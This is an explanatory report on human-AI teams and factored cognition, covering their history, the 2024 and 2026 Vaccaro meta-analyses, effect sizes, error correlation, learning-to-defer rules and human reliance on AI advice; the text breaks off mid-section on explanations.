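# Human-AI teams and factored cognition: how people and AI systems perform complex tasks together

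## What are human-AI teams and factored cognition?

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that jointly produce an answer, a decision or a piece of work. For example, a radiologist might read a scan with a program's assessment beside it, or a copywriter might rework a chatbot's draft. Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by splitting it into many small pieces, giving each piece to a person or model with little knowledge of the rest, and combining the results. Studies of human-AI teams mostly compare the team's performance with that of its members working alone, while studies of factored cognition test whether workers who never see the whole problem can solve it together.

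Both ideas are older than the AI systems that now make them practical. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, predicted a close partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed a research programme to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems, and pictured an architect designing a building on a screen with a computer as his "clerk". In 1998 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov tried such a partnership in public with "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a chess program. *Factored Cognition*, a project that the research non-profit Ought presented in May 2018, explored how to split thinking into parts, with the aim of training AI systems whose reasoning people can follow.

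Tong (2026) argues in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* that the two founders held rival views, with Licklider wanting the computer to be a colleague and Engelbart wanting a tool, and that researchers still argue over which an AI system should be. The contrast is real, but Tong overstates it by making Licklider's computer an equal partner. Licklider did hope to think with a computer as one thinks with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own", but he also gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, and he left goals and evaluation to people.

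### How people and AI systems share the work

Researchers most often study teams in which the AI system advises and a person decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Usually the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer to the same question, and the person chose between the two answers.

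The partners can also take different subtasks. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to estimate how a person would classify them. The model classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be, and passed the rest to the person. Lee and colleagues reversed the usual order of advice. Physical therapists looked at an analysis of a patient and gave the AI system feedback on particular features, and the system then produced the assessment. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the labour in advance.

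Licklider based his argument for dividing work between people and machines on a record of his own time. In the spring and summer of 1957 he noted what he did in the hours he counted as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. Once, he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He admitted that he had a sample of one, but this does not undermine his modest conclusion that machines could do much of the searching, calculating and plotting better than people could.

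Sometimes a person and an AI system take turns working on the same product. Lai and colleagues had an AI system summarize an online post, and a person could then edit the summary. Vaccaro and colleagues count this as divided labour too, though it is a borderline case. People often write and program with chatbots in this way, over many more turns.

In a newer arrangement, one person manages many AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A programmer might have one agent write a feature and another test it, then review what they produce. The person does hardly any of the work directly, and instead divides the task into pieces, assigns them to agents and checks the results. This makes the arrangement closely related to factored cognition.

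### Augmentation and synergy

Let H be the score of the person alone, A the score of the AI alone and T the score of the team. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it (T > H). Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the team does better than either member alone (T > max(H, A)). Synergy implies augmentation, but teams often achieve only augmentation.

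Vaccaro and colleagues report, for example, that people trying to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help from an AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The team beat the people by 14 percentage points, which is augmentation, but fell 4 points short of the AI, so there was no synergy. The average participant working with the AI would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers.

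For the original experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited about 25 people per condition and gave each person 30 reviews. They scripted the AI's advice instead of using a real model. The advice was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 very short ones and 1 of 5 with more than three exclamation marks, or 22 of 30 (73%) overall. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

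One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answers. A further group saw the answers and, for short or excitable reviews, a note on how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type. The 69% fits this last group. Cabrera and colleagues estimated its gain over unaided people at 6 to 22 points (95% confidence interval). People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better overall than people who saw none, so augmentation in this example took more than showing people the answers. The lack of synergy is partly a result of the experimenters' choice of A.

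The same team repeated the experiment with photographs of birds, keeping the scripted accuracy the same, and found synergy. These two results and the three experiments on divided labour are listed below, with the scores that Vaccaro and colleagues give for each.

| Task | Who does what | Person alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Team (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | AI advises, person decides | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
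| Identifying birds | AI advises, person decides | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |
| Assessing therapy patients | Therapist gives feedback, AI assesses | 75% | 87% | 93% | Synergy |
| Classifying images | AI keeps some images, passes on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% | Synergy |
| Summarising a post | AI drafts, person edits | 5.8 of 7 | 4.7 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 | Neither |

Five cases do not make a trend, and these are here to illustrate the definitions. The last row is a useful warning all the same. Editing improved the AI's draft, yet the people who wrote their own summaries did better still. (Quality is all that these scores measure. A person who edits may finish sooner, and for some jobs that would settle the matter.)

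Which comparison to make depends on whether the AI could do the job without the person. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that when people talk about the promise of human-AI teams, they usually mean synergy, since otherwise one would just use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. But where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is the sensible test. An average can also hide what matters most. A doctor who slightly lowers a system's overall accuracy but catches its rare disastrous errors may be well worth having.

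Licklider conceded that in the distant future machines would work without people. He claimed only that there would first be a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers made the main intellectual advances together. He allowed 15 years for this period but said it might last 10 or 500.

### How researchers compare different experiments

Results measured in different units, such as percentages of correct answers, marks out of seven and minutes per task, cannot be combined directly. To pool them, researchers convert each result into an effect size. The relevant one here is Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If people alone average 60 points on a test, teams average 65, and the standard deviation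 is 10, the difference is half a standard deviation, so g is about 0.5.

In symbols, with M₁ and M₂ for the two averages, s for the standard deviation of the two groups taken together and N for the total number of participants:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / s × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

The last factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate the effect. It shrinks the result by about 10% with 10 participants in total, and by less than 2% with 50.

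By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.2 means that the average team does better than about 58% of people working alone, and a g of 0.8 means that it does better than about 79% of them. A negative g means that the team did worse than whatever it was compared with, so the sign of g can depend on the comparison. For the same experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found a pooled g of 0.64 when they compared teams with people alone and −0.23 when they compared teams with their better member.

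One drawback of g is that it divides by the spread of scores, so a gain of 4 percentage points counts as large among people of nearly equal skill and small among people of very mixed skill. It measures how far a team stands out from ordinary variation, but not whether the gain is worth the effort.

### Splitting a question into pieces

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks and combining their results, as offices routinely do. Factored cognition is a demanding version in which the subtasks are small and mostly independent, and whoever does one knows little about the whole task.

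Suppose someone is deciding whether to buy a used car. She sends one friend the service log and asks whether it has any gaps. She asks another what cars of that model, age and mileage usually sell for, and a third what the insurance would cost. None of them knows why she is asking, and each needs only ten minutes. She combines their answers to decide whether to buy the car.

This works well until the pieces turn out to depend on each other. The friend with the service log finds that nobody changed the oil for three years, but the friend who looked up prices doesn't know this and reports what a well-kept car would fetch. The buyer will pay too much unless she notices that the first answer undermines the second and asks a new question. The main dispute about factored cognition is whether hard problems can be split into pieces that are independent enough, or whether someone can always handle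 the remaining dependencies by asking further questions.

Ought argues for optimism with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer. You could not answer a technical question from a branch of physics you had never studied. You could answer more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers immediately. If the copies could delegate too, which Ought calls iterated amplification, it would no longer be obvious which questions you could not answer.

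Ought divides tasks into small pieces for workers who don't know the background, even though a colleague who does is usually more help, because machine learning needs examples to learn from. A model can imitate little of a week's thought inside one person's head, but a great deal of a thousand short steps, each written down with everything relevant to it. In a 2022 tutorial, Ought adds that when a system works through steps people understand, a supervisor can check its reasoning as it goes, rather than having only the final result to judge, as with a system trained only on final results.

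Engelbart anticipated part of this idea in 1962. He observed that people can take only small steps in understanding, but can solve large problems because language, tools and methods break those problems into small enough steps. He called the resulting structures process hierarchies, in which, for example, pencil strokes make up letters and letters make up a piece of writing. In his account, one person carries out all the steps and keeps the purpose in mind throughout. Ought made the much bolder proposal of giving the steps to separate workers, with no one person following the whole task.

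### Why the two subjects belong together

Factored cognition is one proposal for dividing work in a human-AI team. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that teams often disappoint on decisions because the person and the AI each produce a complete answer, and that they would do better if the AI did only the parts it is clearly better at. To divide work this way, a team must first break the task into parts, which is called decomposition.

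The other link is supervision. As AI systems take on longer and more specialised work, their supervisors will see more output that they cannot reliably judge unaided, such as a program too long to read or a proof in an unfamiliar field. Methods for supervising AI on such tasks are called scalable oversight. Most of them give the supervisor AI help. One assistant might point to suspicious passages in the program, or several might break the proof into steps that a non-specialist can check one at a time. The supervisor and assistants form a human-AI team that produces a verdict, and H, A and T apply to verdicts as they do to hotel reviews.

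The comparison with the AI alone has a different meaning when the task is to supervise an AI. A shop that wants to remove fake reviews can drop the person and rely on the AI's 73% accuracy. A supervisor cannot leave the verdict to the AI in the same way, because it is uncertain whether an AI's judgement can be trusted. The first requirement is therefore augmentation, which means that the supervisor judges better with help than without it. An assistant with the same blind spots as the system under review could fail this requirement by making a supervisor more confident but no more accurate. The only way to find out is to measure T on tasks where the experimenter already knows the right answer.

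## Do people and AI perform better together than apart?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but a human-AI team does worse than the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this in a 2024 meta-analysis of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers found it again in an automated meta-analysis of only generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and image generators that produce text, pictures or code. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence for the finding. Neither average is a good predictor of how a particular team will do, because results vary enormously between experiments.

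### The 2024 meta-analysis

For the first analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases and kept the 74 papers, out of 5,126, that reported H, A and T. These papers contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 effect sizes. About nine in ten of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people picked from a set of options or gave a number. In 65 of the 370, the experimenters had simulated the AI, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their hotel reviews.

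The pooled effect was 0.64 for augmentation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and −0.23 for synergy (−0.39 to −0.07), so chance is unlikely to explain either. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that the negative synergy was "our most surprising finding", since many people would have expected the combination to perform much better.

In two further comparisons in the paper's supplement, teams beat their weaker member by a very large margin (g = 1.14) and the AI alone by 0.30, though the interval for the second just includes zero. The typical team therefore performed between its two members, much nearer the better one. T falls short of max(H, A), but the experimenters could pick the better member because they had seen all the scores. Anyone who does not know in advance which member is better cannot make that choice. A clinic that has never tested its software against its doctors, for example,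 might reasonably prefer the team, because choosing the wrong member would reduce performance more than using the team would.

Augmentation, by contrast, is an easy test to pass. One referee of the 2024 paper remarks, in the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Human Behaviour, that Google, Word and PowerPoint would pass it too. Vaccaro and colleagues had called augmentation "weak synergy" and renamed it on the referee's advice.

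### The automated meta-analysis of 2026

An ordinary meta-analysis starts to go out of date when its authors stop searching for studies. To avoid this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gave nearly all the work in *AutoAnalysis* to AI agents that repeat it on a schedule. The researchers set the rules for including studies beforehand. A study had to be a peer-reviewed experiment in English that used a real generative AI system and had scores for both the person alone and the team. It did not need a score for the AI alone.

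The search started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and from the studies covered by twelve earlier reviews. For every study that passes a full reading, an agent collects the papers that cite it and the papers it cites, then repeats the process for those that pass. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened their titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full text of each, accepted 420 papers, and recorded the averages, standard deviations, numbers of participants, and features such as the type of task.

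The 2026 analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments. Teams did better than people alone by g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Both results are slightly worse than in 2024, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The second average rests on much less evidence, because only 54 of the experiments, with 171 effect sizes, had tested the AI alone. The two averages therefore mostly describe different experiments, unlike in 2024, when they described the same ones.

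To test the agents' reliability, the three researchers checked their work on 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full reading and extraction), which they call a sanity check. They also had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, re-examine 30 randomly drawn papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their decisions on full papers, where the disagreements arose because it could not access the text. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

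A clean sample of 30 is somewhat reassuring about the numbers, although it is still compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten. Such a sample is much less reassuring about missed studies. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records. If it was wrong about 1% of them, some 130 eligible papers are missing, compared with 420 included. A random sample of 30 screening decisions would contain about 25 rejections, and most such samples would include none of these mistakes. Missing papers would bias the averages only if they differed from the ones the agents kept, but no one has checked whether they do. *AutoAnalysis* itself calls for larger, independent audits.

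### What makes the result better or worse

A moderator is a feature of an experiment that is associated with a larger or smaller effect. The two analyses examine some of the same moderators but agree on few of them.

| Feature of the experiment | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is stronger alone | Synergy where the person is stronger, losses where the AI is; augmentation larger where the AI is stronger | Augmentation larger where the AI is stronger |
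| Creation or decision task | Creation tasks better for synergy | AI's lead over people concentrated in decision tasks |
| Divided labour | No significant difference | More augmentation and more synergy |
| AI gives an explanation | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| Crowdworkers or others | No significant difference | Less augmentation for crowdworkers |

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the relative strength of the person and the AI had the largest effect. Where the person was better alone, teams showed synergy of 0.46. Where the AI was better alone, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54, though they still beat the unaided person by 0.74. The hotel-review experiment, with its stronger AI, fits this pattern. When the person is stronger, max(H, A) is just H, so augmentation and synergy are the same comparison, and any useful advice from the AI produces synergy. Improving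 on a stronger AI is much harder, because the person must rely on it in the right cases and the two must make different mistakes.

*AutoAnalysis* also finds the augmentation half of this pattern. Teams beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the person was (p = 0.007, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if which member was stronger had no effect). This is the only moderator result that clearly holds in both analyses.

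The 2024 result on creation tasks is too weak to support the hopes placed in it. Synergy averaged 0.19 where people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, and −0.27 where they made decisions. The difference between the two was significant, but the gain of 0.19 was not, since it came from only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that a machine does well. That may be right, but their figures are also consistent with the gain coming from weak AI. On creation tasks the teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by only 0.52, so the AI was usually the weaker member, and teams with a weaker AI did well on all kinds of task. In the 2026 data, people and AI did about equally well alone on creation tasks, so if the earlier advantage depended on weak AI, it may no longer exist.

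The evidence for divided labour, by contrast, grew stronger between 2024 and 2026. The three experiments with divided labour in the 2024 data gave a pooled synergy of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect was positive or negative. In 2026, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues had predicted this, and it is encouraging for factored cognition. But the synergy result is fragile because the 2026 analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Testing ten features that make no difference gives about a one in four chance of at least one p-value that low.

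Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that explanations made no meaningful difference to synergy, which averaged −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. They suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion was too hasty. They re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had any chance to learn, and found that most had none. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

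Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of synergy (g = −0.31), while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30. Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful, since people can only learn which explanations to believe by seeing how the cases turn out. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, participants did move towards the better-performing AI over time when they had informative signals. However, the estimated gain is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other features of the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference.

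In the 2026 analysis, however, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.002). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because chatbots give explanations in sentences that users can question, while many older systems displayed highlighted words or feature scores.

Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, gained less from generative AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), though in 2024 the two groups gained about equally. Crowdworkers may put in less effort, or researchers may give them tasks on which AI helps less. *AutoAnalysis* cannot separate such explanations, because it tests each feature individually and the features occur together in the same experiments. It therefore calls all its moderator results exploratory and recommends testing them in controlled experiments.

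### How far to trust the averages

The augmentation figures are probably somewhat too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results tended to go unpublished. A standard method for estimating the number of missing studies added none in 2026, but *AutoAnalysis* says this does not settle the matter. Neither analysis found a significant pattern of this kind for synergy, and a preference for publishing successes is unlikely to explain a negative synergy average because it would push the average up. Extreme results affect the synergy average more. Leaving out the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments shrank the 2026 loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remained significant.

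The 54 experiments may also be unrepresentative. Researchers are most likely to test an AI alone when it can plausibly do the whole job, and in those cases a person has least to add. Both synergy averages leave out work that neither the person nor the AI can do alone. Choosing the better member after seeing the scores also biases the comparison slightly against the team, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

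Hedges' g puts the experiments' measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, but an employer would not treat them as interchangeable. A referee for Nature Human Behaviour pointed out that an AI with a human supervisor will be much slower than the AI alone. In experiments that measure speed, adding a supervisor will therefore tend to appear to make performance worse.

Finally, the 2026 analysis includes no preprints or working papers, and peer review takes time, so the AI systems in its experiments are older than those people now use. They are also almost certainly weaker than the ones that read the papers for the analysis. If the pattern of relative strength persists, stronger models should raise augmentation and make synergy rarer. Something like this may already have happened. In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from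 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible signs of progress. But the later average of −0.35 is no evidence that the rise continued. Teams may have improved while the AI alone improved faster.

### Why many teams succeed although the average is negative

In both analyses, over 90% of the variation between results came from something other than random sampling error. This share, called I², was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one. The experiments therefore measured different underlying effects, with some combinations of person, AI and task working much better than others.

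Figures in the 2024 supplement imply that the true effects varied around their average of −0.23 with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% lie above zero. Similarly, 140 of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy (44%) were positive. Some of these were tiny, so the share of teams with a worthwhile gain is smaller. When a referee doubted that teams could often beat their better member, Vaccaro and colleagues listed five papers that had found synergy, including one on translating code between programming languages.

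The same reasoning applies to augmentation. In 2024 those effects had an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of about 0.63, so roughly one in six would fall below zero, meaning that people did worse with the AI's help than without it.

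## When can a team beat its better member, and why does it often fall short?

A team can beat its better member only if the person and the AI make different mistakes and the team can tell whom to trust when they disagree. Many teams fall short because the mistakes overlap. Others fall short because they choose the wrong answer even though one member has the right one.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same yes/no questions, and the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. Assume their errors are independent, so the AI does just as well on the questions the person gets wrong as on the others. Both are then right on 68% of the questions (0.80 × 0.85), only the person is right on 12%, only the AI is right on 17%, and both are wrong on 3%.

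With two possible answers, one member must be right whenever they disagree. A team that always chose correctly in disagreements would score 97%, which is its ceiling. If the team chooses correctly in a share q of disagreements, and keeps the shared answer whenever its members agree, its score is

T = 68% + 29% × q

To beat the AI's 85%, q must exceed 17/29, or about 59%. Tossing a coin gives 82.5%, halfway between the two members.

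With the same accuracies as before, the person and the AI might instead fail on many of the same questions. Error correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 when errors are independent, 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same questions, and negative when one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% |
| Only the person right | 12% | 5% |
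| Only the AI right | 17% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.49 |
| Ceiling for the team | 97% | 90% |
| Correct choices needed in disagreements to beat the AI | 59% | 67% |
| Team's score with 70% correct choices | 88.3% | 85.5% |

The overlap in errors lowers the team's maximum possible accuracy by 7 points and raises the share of disagreements it must resolve correctly to match the AI from 59% to 67%. A team that resolves 70% of disagreements correctly beats the AI by 3.3 points when errors are independent, but by only half a point when they are correlated. Few experiments are large enough to detect a half-point gain.

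A stronger AI is much harder for the team to beat. If the AI were right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the person would have to choose correctly in 83% of disagreements just to match it, and even perfect choices would add only 4 points. This is one reason synergy is rarer when the AI is the stronger member.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this arithmetic. They assume the team keeps any answer its members share. The team then beats the AI exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where the person overrules the AI. It beats the person exactly when the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the person gives way to it, and synergy requires both conditions to hold.

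They also counted the outcomes in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The last two columns below show the results of applying the worked example's arithmetic to those counts.

| What clinicians judged | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Correct choices in disagreements | Needed for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
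| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |

Only the three teams that exceeded the threshold achieved synergy. In all three, the clinicians were slightly better than the AI, so the threshold was low. These studies are better as illustrations than as a guide to how often synergy occurs, because five of the seven simulated the AI, and the striking result for spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

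### What a rule for combining answers can guarantee

If people choose badly between the two answers, a formula could perhaps choose for them. Several research groups have worked out how well a formula can do given both answers and each member's confidence.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks sorted the same 4,800 images. In the researchers' model, the person and the network each score every category, and the right category scores higher on average. The scores follow a bell curve around their averages, and the person's scores may be correlated with the network's. A program learns these patterns from images with known answers, then combines the person's and the network's answers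 on new images.

For two equally good members, the mathematics simplifies. Call a member's strength the amount by which the right category stands out from the noise. The strength of the pair is then

strength of one member × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. If ρ is 1, the second member adds nothing, and if ρ is 0, the pair is 41% stronger than one member. Steyvers and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. By the formula, a person would gain 20% in strength from an equally good network but only 8% from a second person.

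A network is less useful as a partner when it is much more or less accurate than the person. Across 320 comparisons, a person paired with a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Beating both pairs is a harder test than synergy, which compares the team with each member working alone.

On the noisiest images, the combined answers were right 74.8% of the time when the program used both members' confidence and accounted for which categories each tended to confuse, compared with 63.6% when it used only their answers. Asking people how sure they are is therefore an easy way to improve the combined answers, at least when the program has plenty of labelled examples to learn from.

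A team without such examples has no guarantee at all. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered yes/no questions on which the team knows each member's confidence but has no record of how their errors overlap. They assumed that a fixed formula turns the two confidences into an answer, and that both members are calibrated (for example, each is right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident). They proved that unless the formula essentially always follows the same member, it does worse than even the weaker member in some situations. The result applies to averaging the two probabilities and to following whichever member is more confident.

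In a hypothetical example, a team answers 300 questions in three batches of 100 by following its more confident member.

| Batch | Person's confidence | Person right | AI's confidence | AI right | Team follows | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100 | 80% | 80 | AI | 80 |
| 2 | 70% | 40 | 60% | 100 | Person | 40 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 60% | 20 | AI | 20 |
| All | | 190 | | 200 | | 140 |

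Both members are calibrated. The person is 70% confident on 200 questions and gets 140 right, while the AI is 60% confident on 200 and gets 120 right. Yet the team gets only 47% right, worse than tossing a coin. Each member's confidence is accurate on average but misleading in the batches of questions where it decides the team's answer.

The one exception is a calibrated member who is completely certain. Such a member is always right, so the team can safely follow them, but being 95% sure is not enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other overrule it only when certain of an obvious mistake.

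The theorem is about the worst case, and the batches above are contrived to produce it. Averaging or following confidence may still work well in practice. Peng and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't apply if the members' errors are independent, or if the team can learn from records of who was right when they disagreed. Someone who has just installed a new AI tool usually can't count on either condition.

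In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the stronger claim that when the correlation between members' errors is above a critical value, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better member. They assume that each member's evidence follows a bell curve, and they exclude discussions in which members come up with new answers. For two equally accurate members who do little better than chance, they put the critical value at about the members' accuracy, or roughly 0.5.

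This threshold is not safe to use elsewhere. For the members in the worked example, who are right 80% and 85% of the time, the formula gives a critical correlation of 3.15, although no correlation can exceed 1. The claim also seems to conflict with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally good members gain at any correlation below 1. Guo and colleagues only sketch their proofs, so it is hard to tell why the two disagree.

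Their data, from 4,000 pairings of people and networks in the noisy-photograph experiment, are more useful than the threshold. Pairs with error correlations below the estimated threshold beat their better member by 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence was a much better guide than the other's to whether it was right. Gains averaged 5.8 points in the third of pairs where this difference was largest and 2.1 points in the third where it was smallest.

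### Do language models make the same mistakes as people?

Language models learn largely from human writing, so they might share more of people's mistakes than image classifiers do. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) tested this on forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

Byun and Wilder's theory starts with a person who does not know how good the AI is and wants a way of using it that cannot make forecasts worse on average. They prove that such a way exists if the AI's forecasts track the truth at least slightly and its errors have a zero or negative correlation with the person's. If the correlation is positive, the AI must be more informative, or the person less accurate, to make up for it. A person who knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Byun and Wilder call an improvement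 on the person alone "complementarity", but this report calls it augmentation.

The correlation between the model's errors and people's was 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict effect sizes. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts. The researchers then tried to make the model's errors differ more from people's, for instance by telling it to argue against the obvious answer or to look for what others had missed. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation, which was the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments. In that case, combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

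The figure of 0.96 needs caution because the human forecasts on ForecastBench had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that answering "50%" to every yes/no question would normally score. Telling the model to be contrarian also more than halved its error. Competent forecasters should not be that easy to beat, so there may be a problem with the data or the scoring. The survey experiments are more believable, and they suggest moderate overlap and some room for improvement. But nobody in this study saw the model's forecasts before making their own, so the study cannot show how well people would use them.

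### Sending each case to one party

Another option is learning to defer, in which a rule sends each case to either the person or the AI to decide alone, so nobody has to choose between two answers. To build the rule, developers collect cases with known answers, record what the person and the AI each said, and train a model to predict which of the two is more likely to be right on a new case. Hemmer and colleagues did something similar in the image experiment described earlier, where the AI kept some images and passed the rest to people.

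In the worked example, a perfect rule would also score 97%. It would send the person the 12% of questions that only the person gets right, send the AI the 17% that only the AI gets right, and send the rest to either. A real rule has less information than a person comparing two answers, because it must assign each question before both answers are available. But the person has to look at only some of the cases, which may matter more to a clinic with a backlog than a percentage point of accuracy.

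The no-free-lunch theorem explains why developers need records of both parties' answers to the same cases. An AI's confidence shows how often it is right in general, not whether the person would do better on this case. Records of both parties' answers are expensive and can go out of date when a new version of the AI arrives or the person improves. Guo and colleagues cite a proof by Mozannar and colleagues that finding the best pairing of a model and a deferral rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, so in practice developers have to settle for a good approximation.

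### Why people choose badly

In most human-AI teams, a person still makes the final choice, and can err by following the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, can cause either error. People who see the AI's answer first may drift towards it, while people who give their own first may defend it. Often, people make these errors simply because they don't know where the AI tends to fail.

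Under-reliance was the main problem in the clinical studies. On the knee scans, the radiologists' first answers differed from the AI's 507 times. The AI was right in 284 of these cases, but the radiologists switched to its answer in only 46 of them. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one from the AI 21 times. In six of the seven studies, clinicians rejected good advice more often than they gave up a correct first answer for bad advice.

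Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians in all four studies often overruled the AI and were wrong more than half the time when they did. The researchers attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these counts suggest nearly the opposite.

In the data from all seven studies, clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Campagner and colleagues recommend this order because it makes people think for themselves, and it probably protects against blind acceptance. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it, and the counts may reflect that reluctance. The clinicians may also simply have distrusted the AI. Separating the two explanations would require comparing both orders, and the counts include no clinicians who saw the advice first.

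### Do explanations help?

A good explanation should help a person judge whether an AI's advice is sound. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in the experiments that seemed to confirm this, the AI was usually far more accurate than its users. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI and its explanations, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them judge when to agree.

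For their own experiment, they picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

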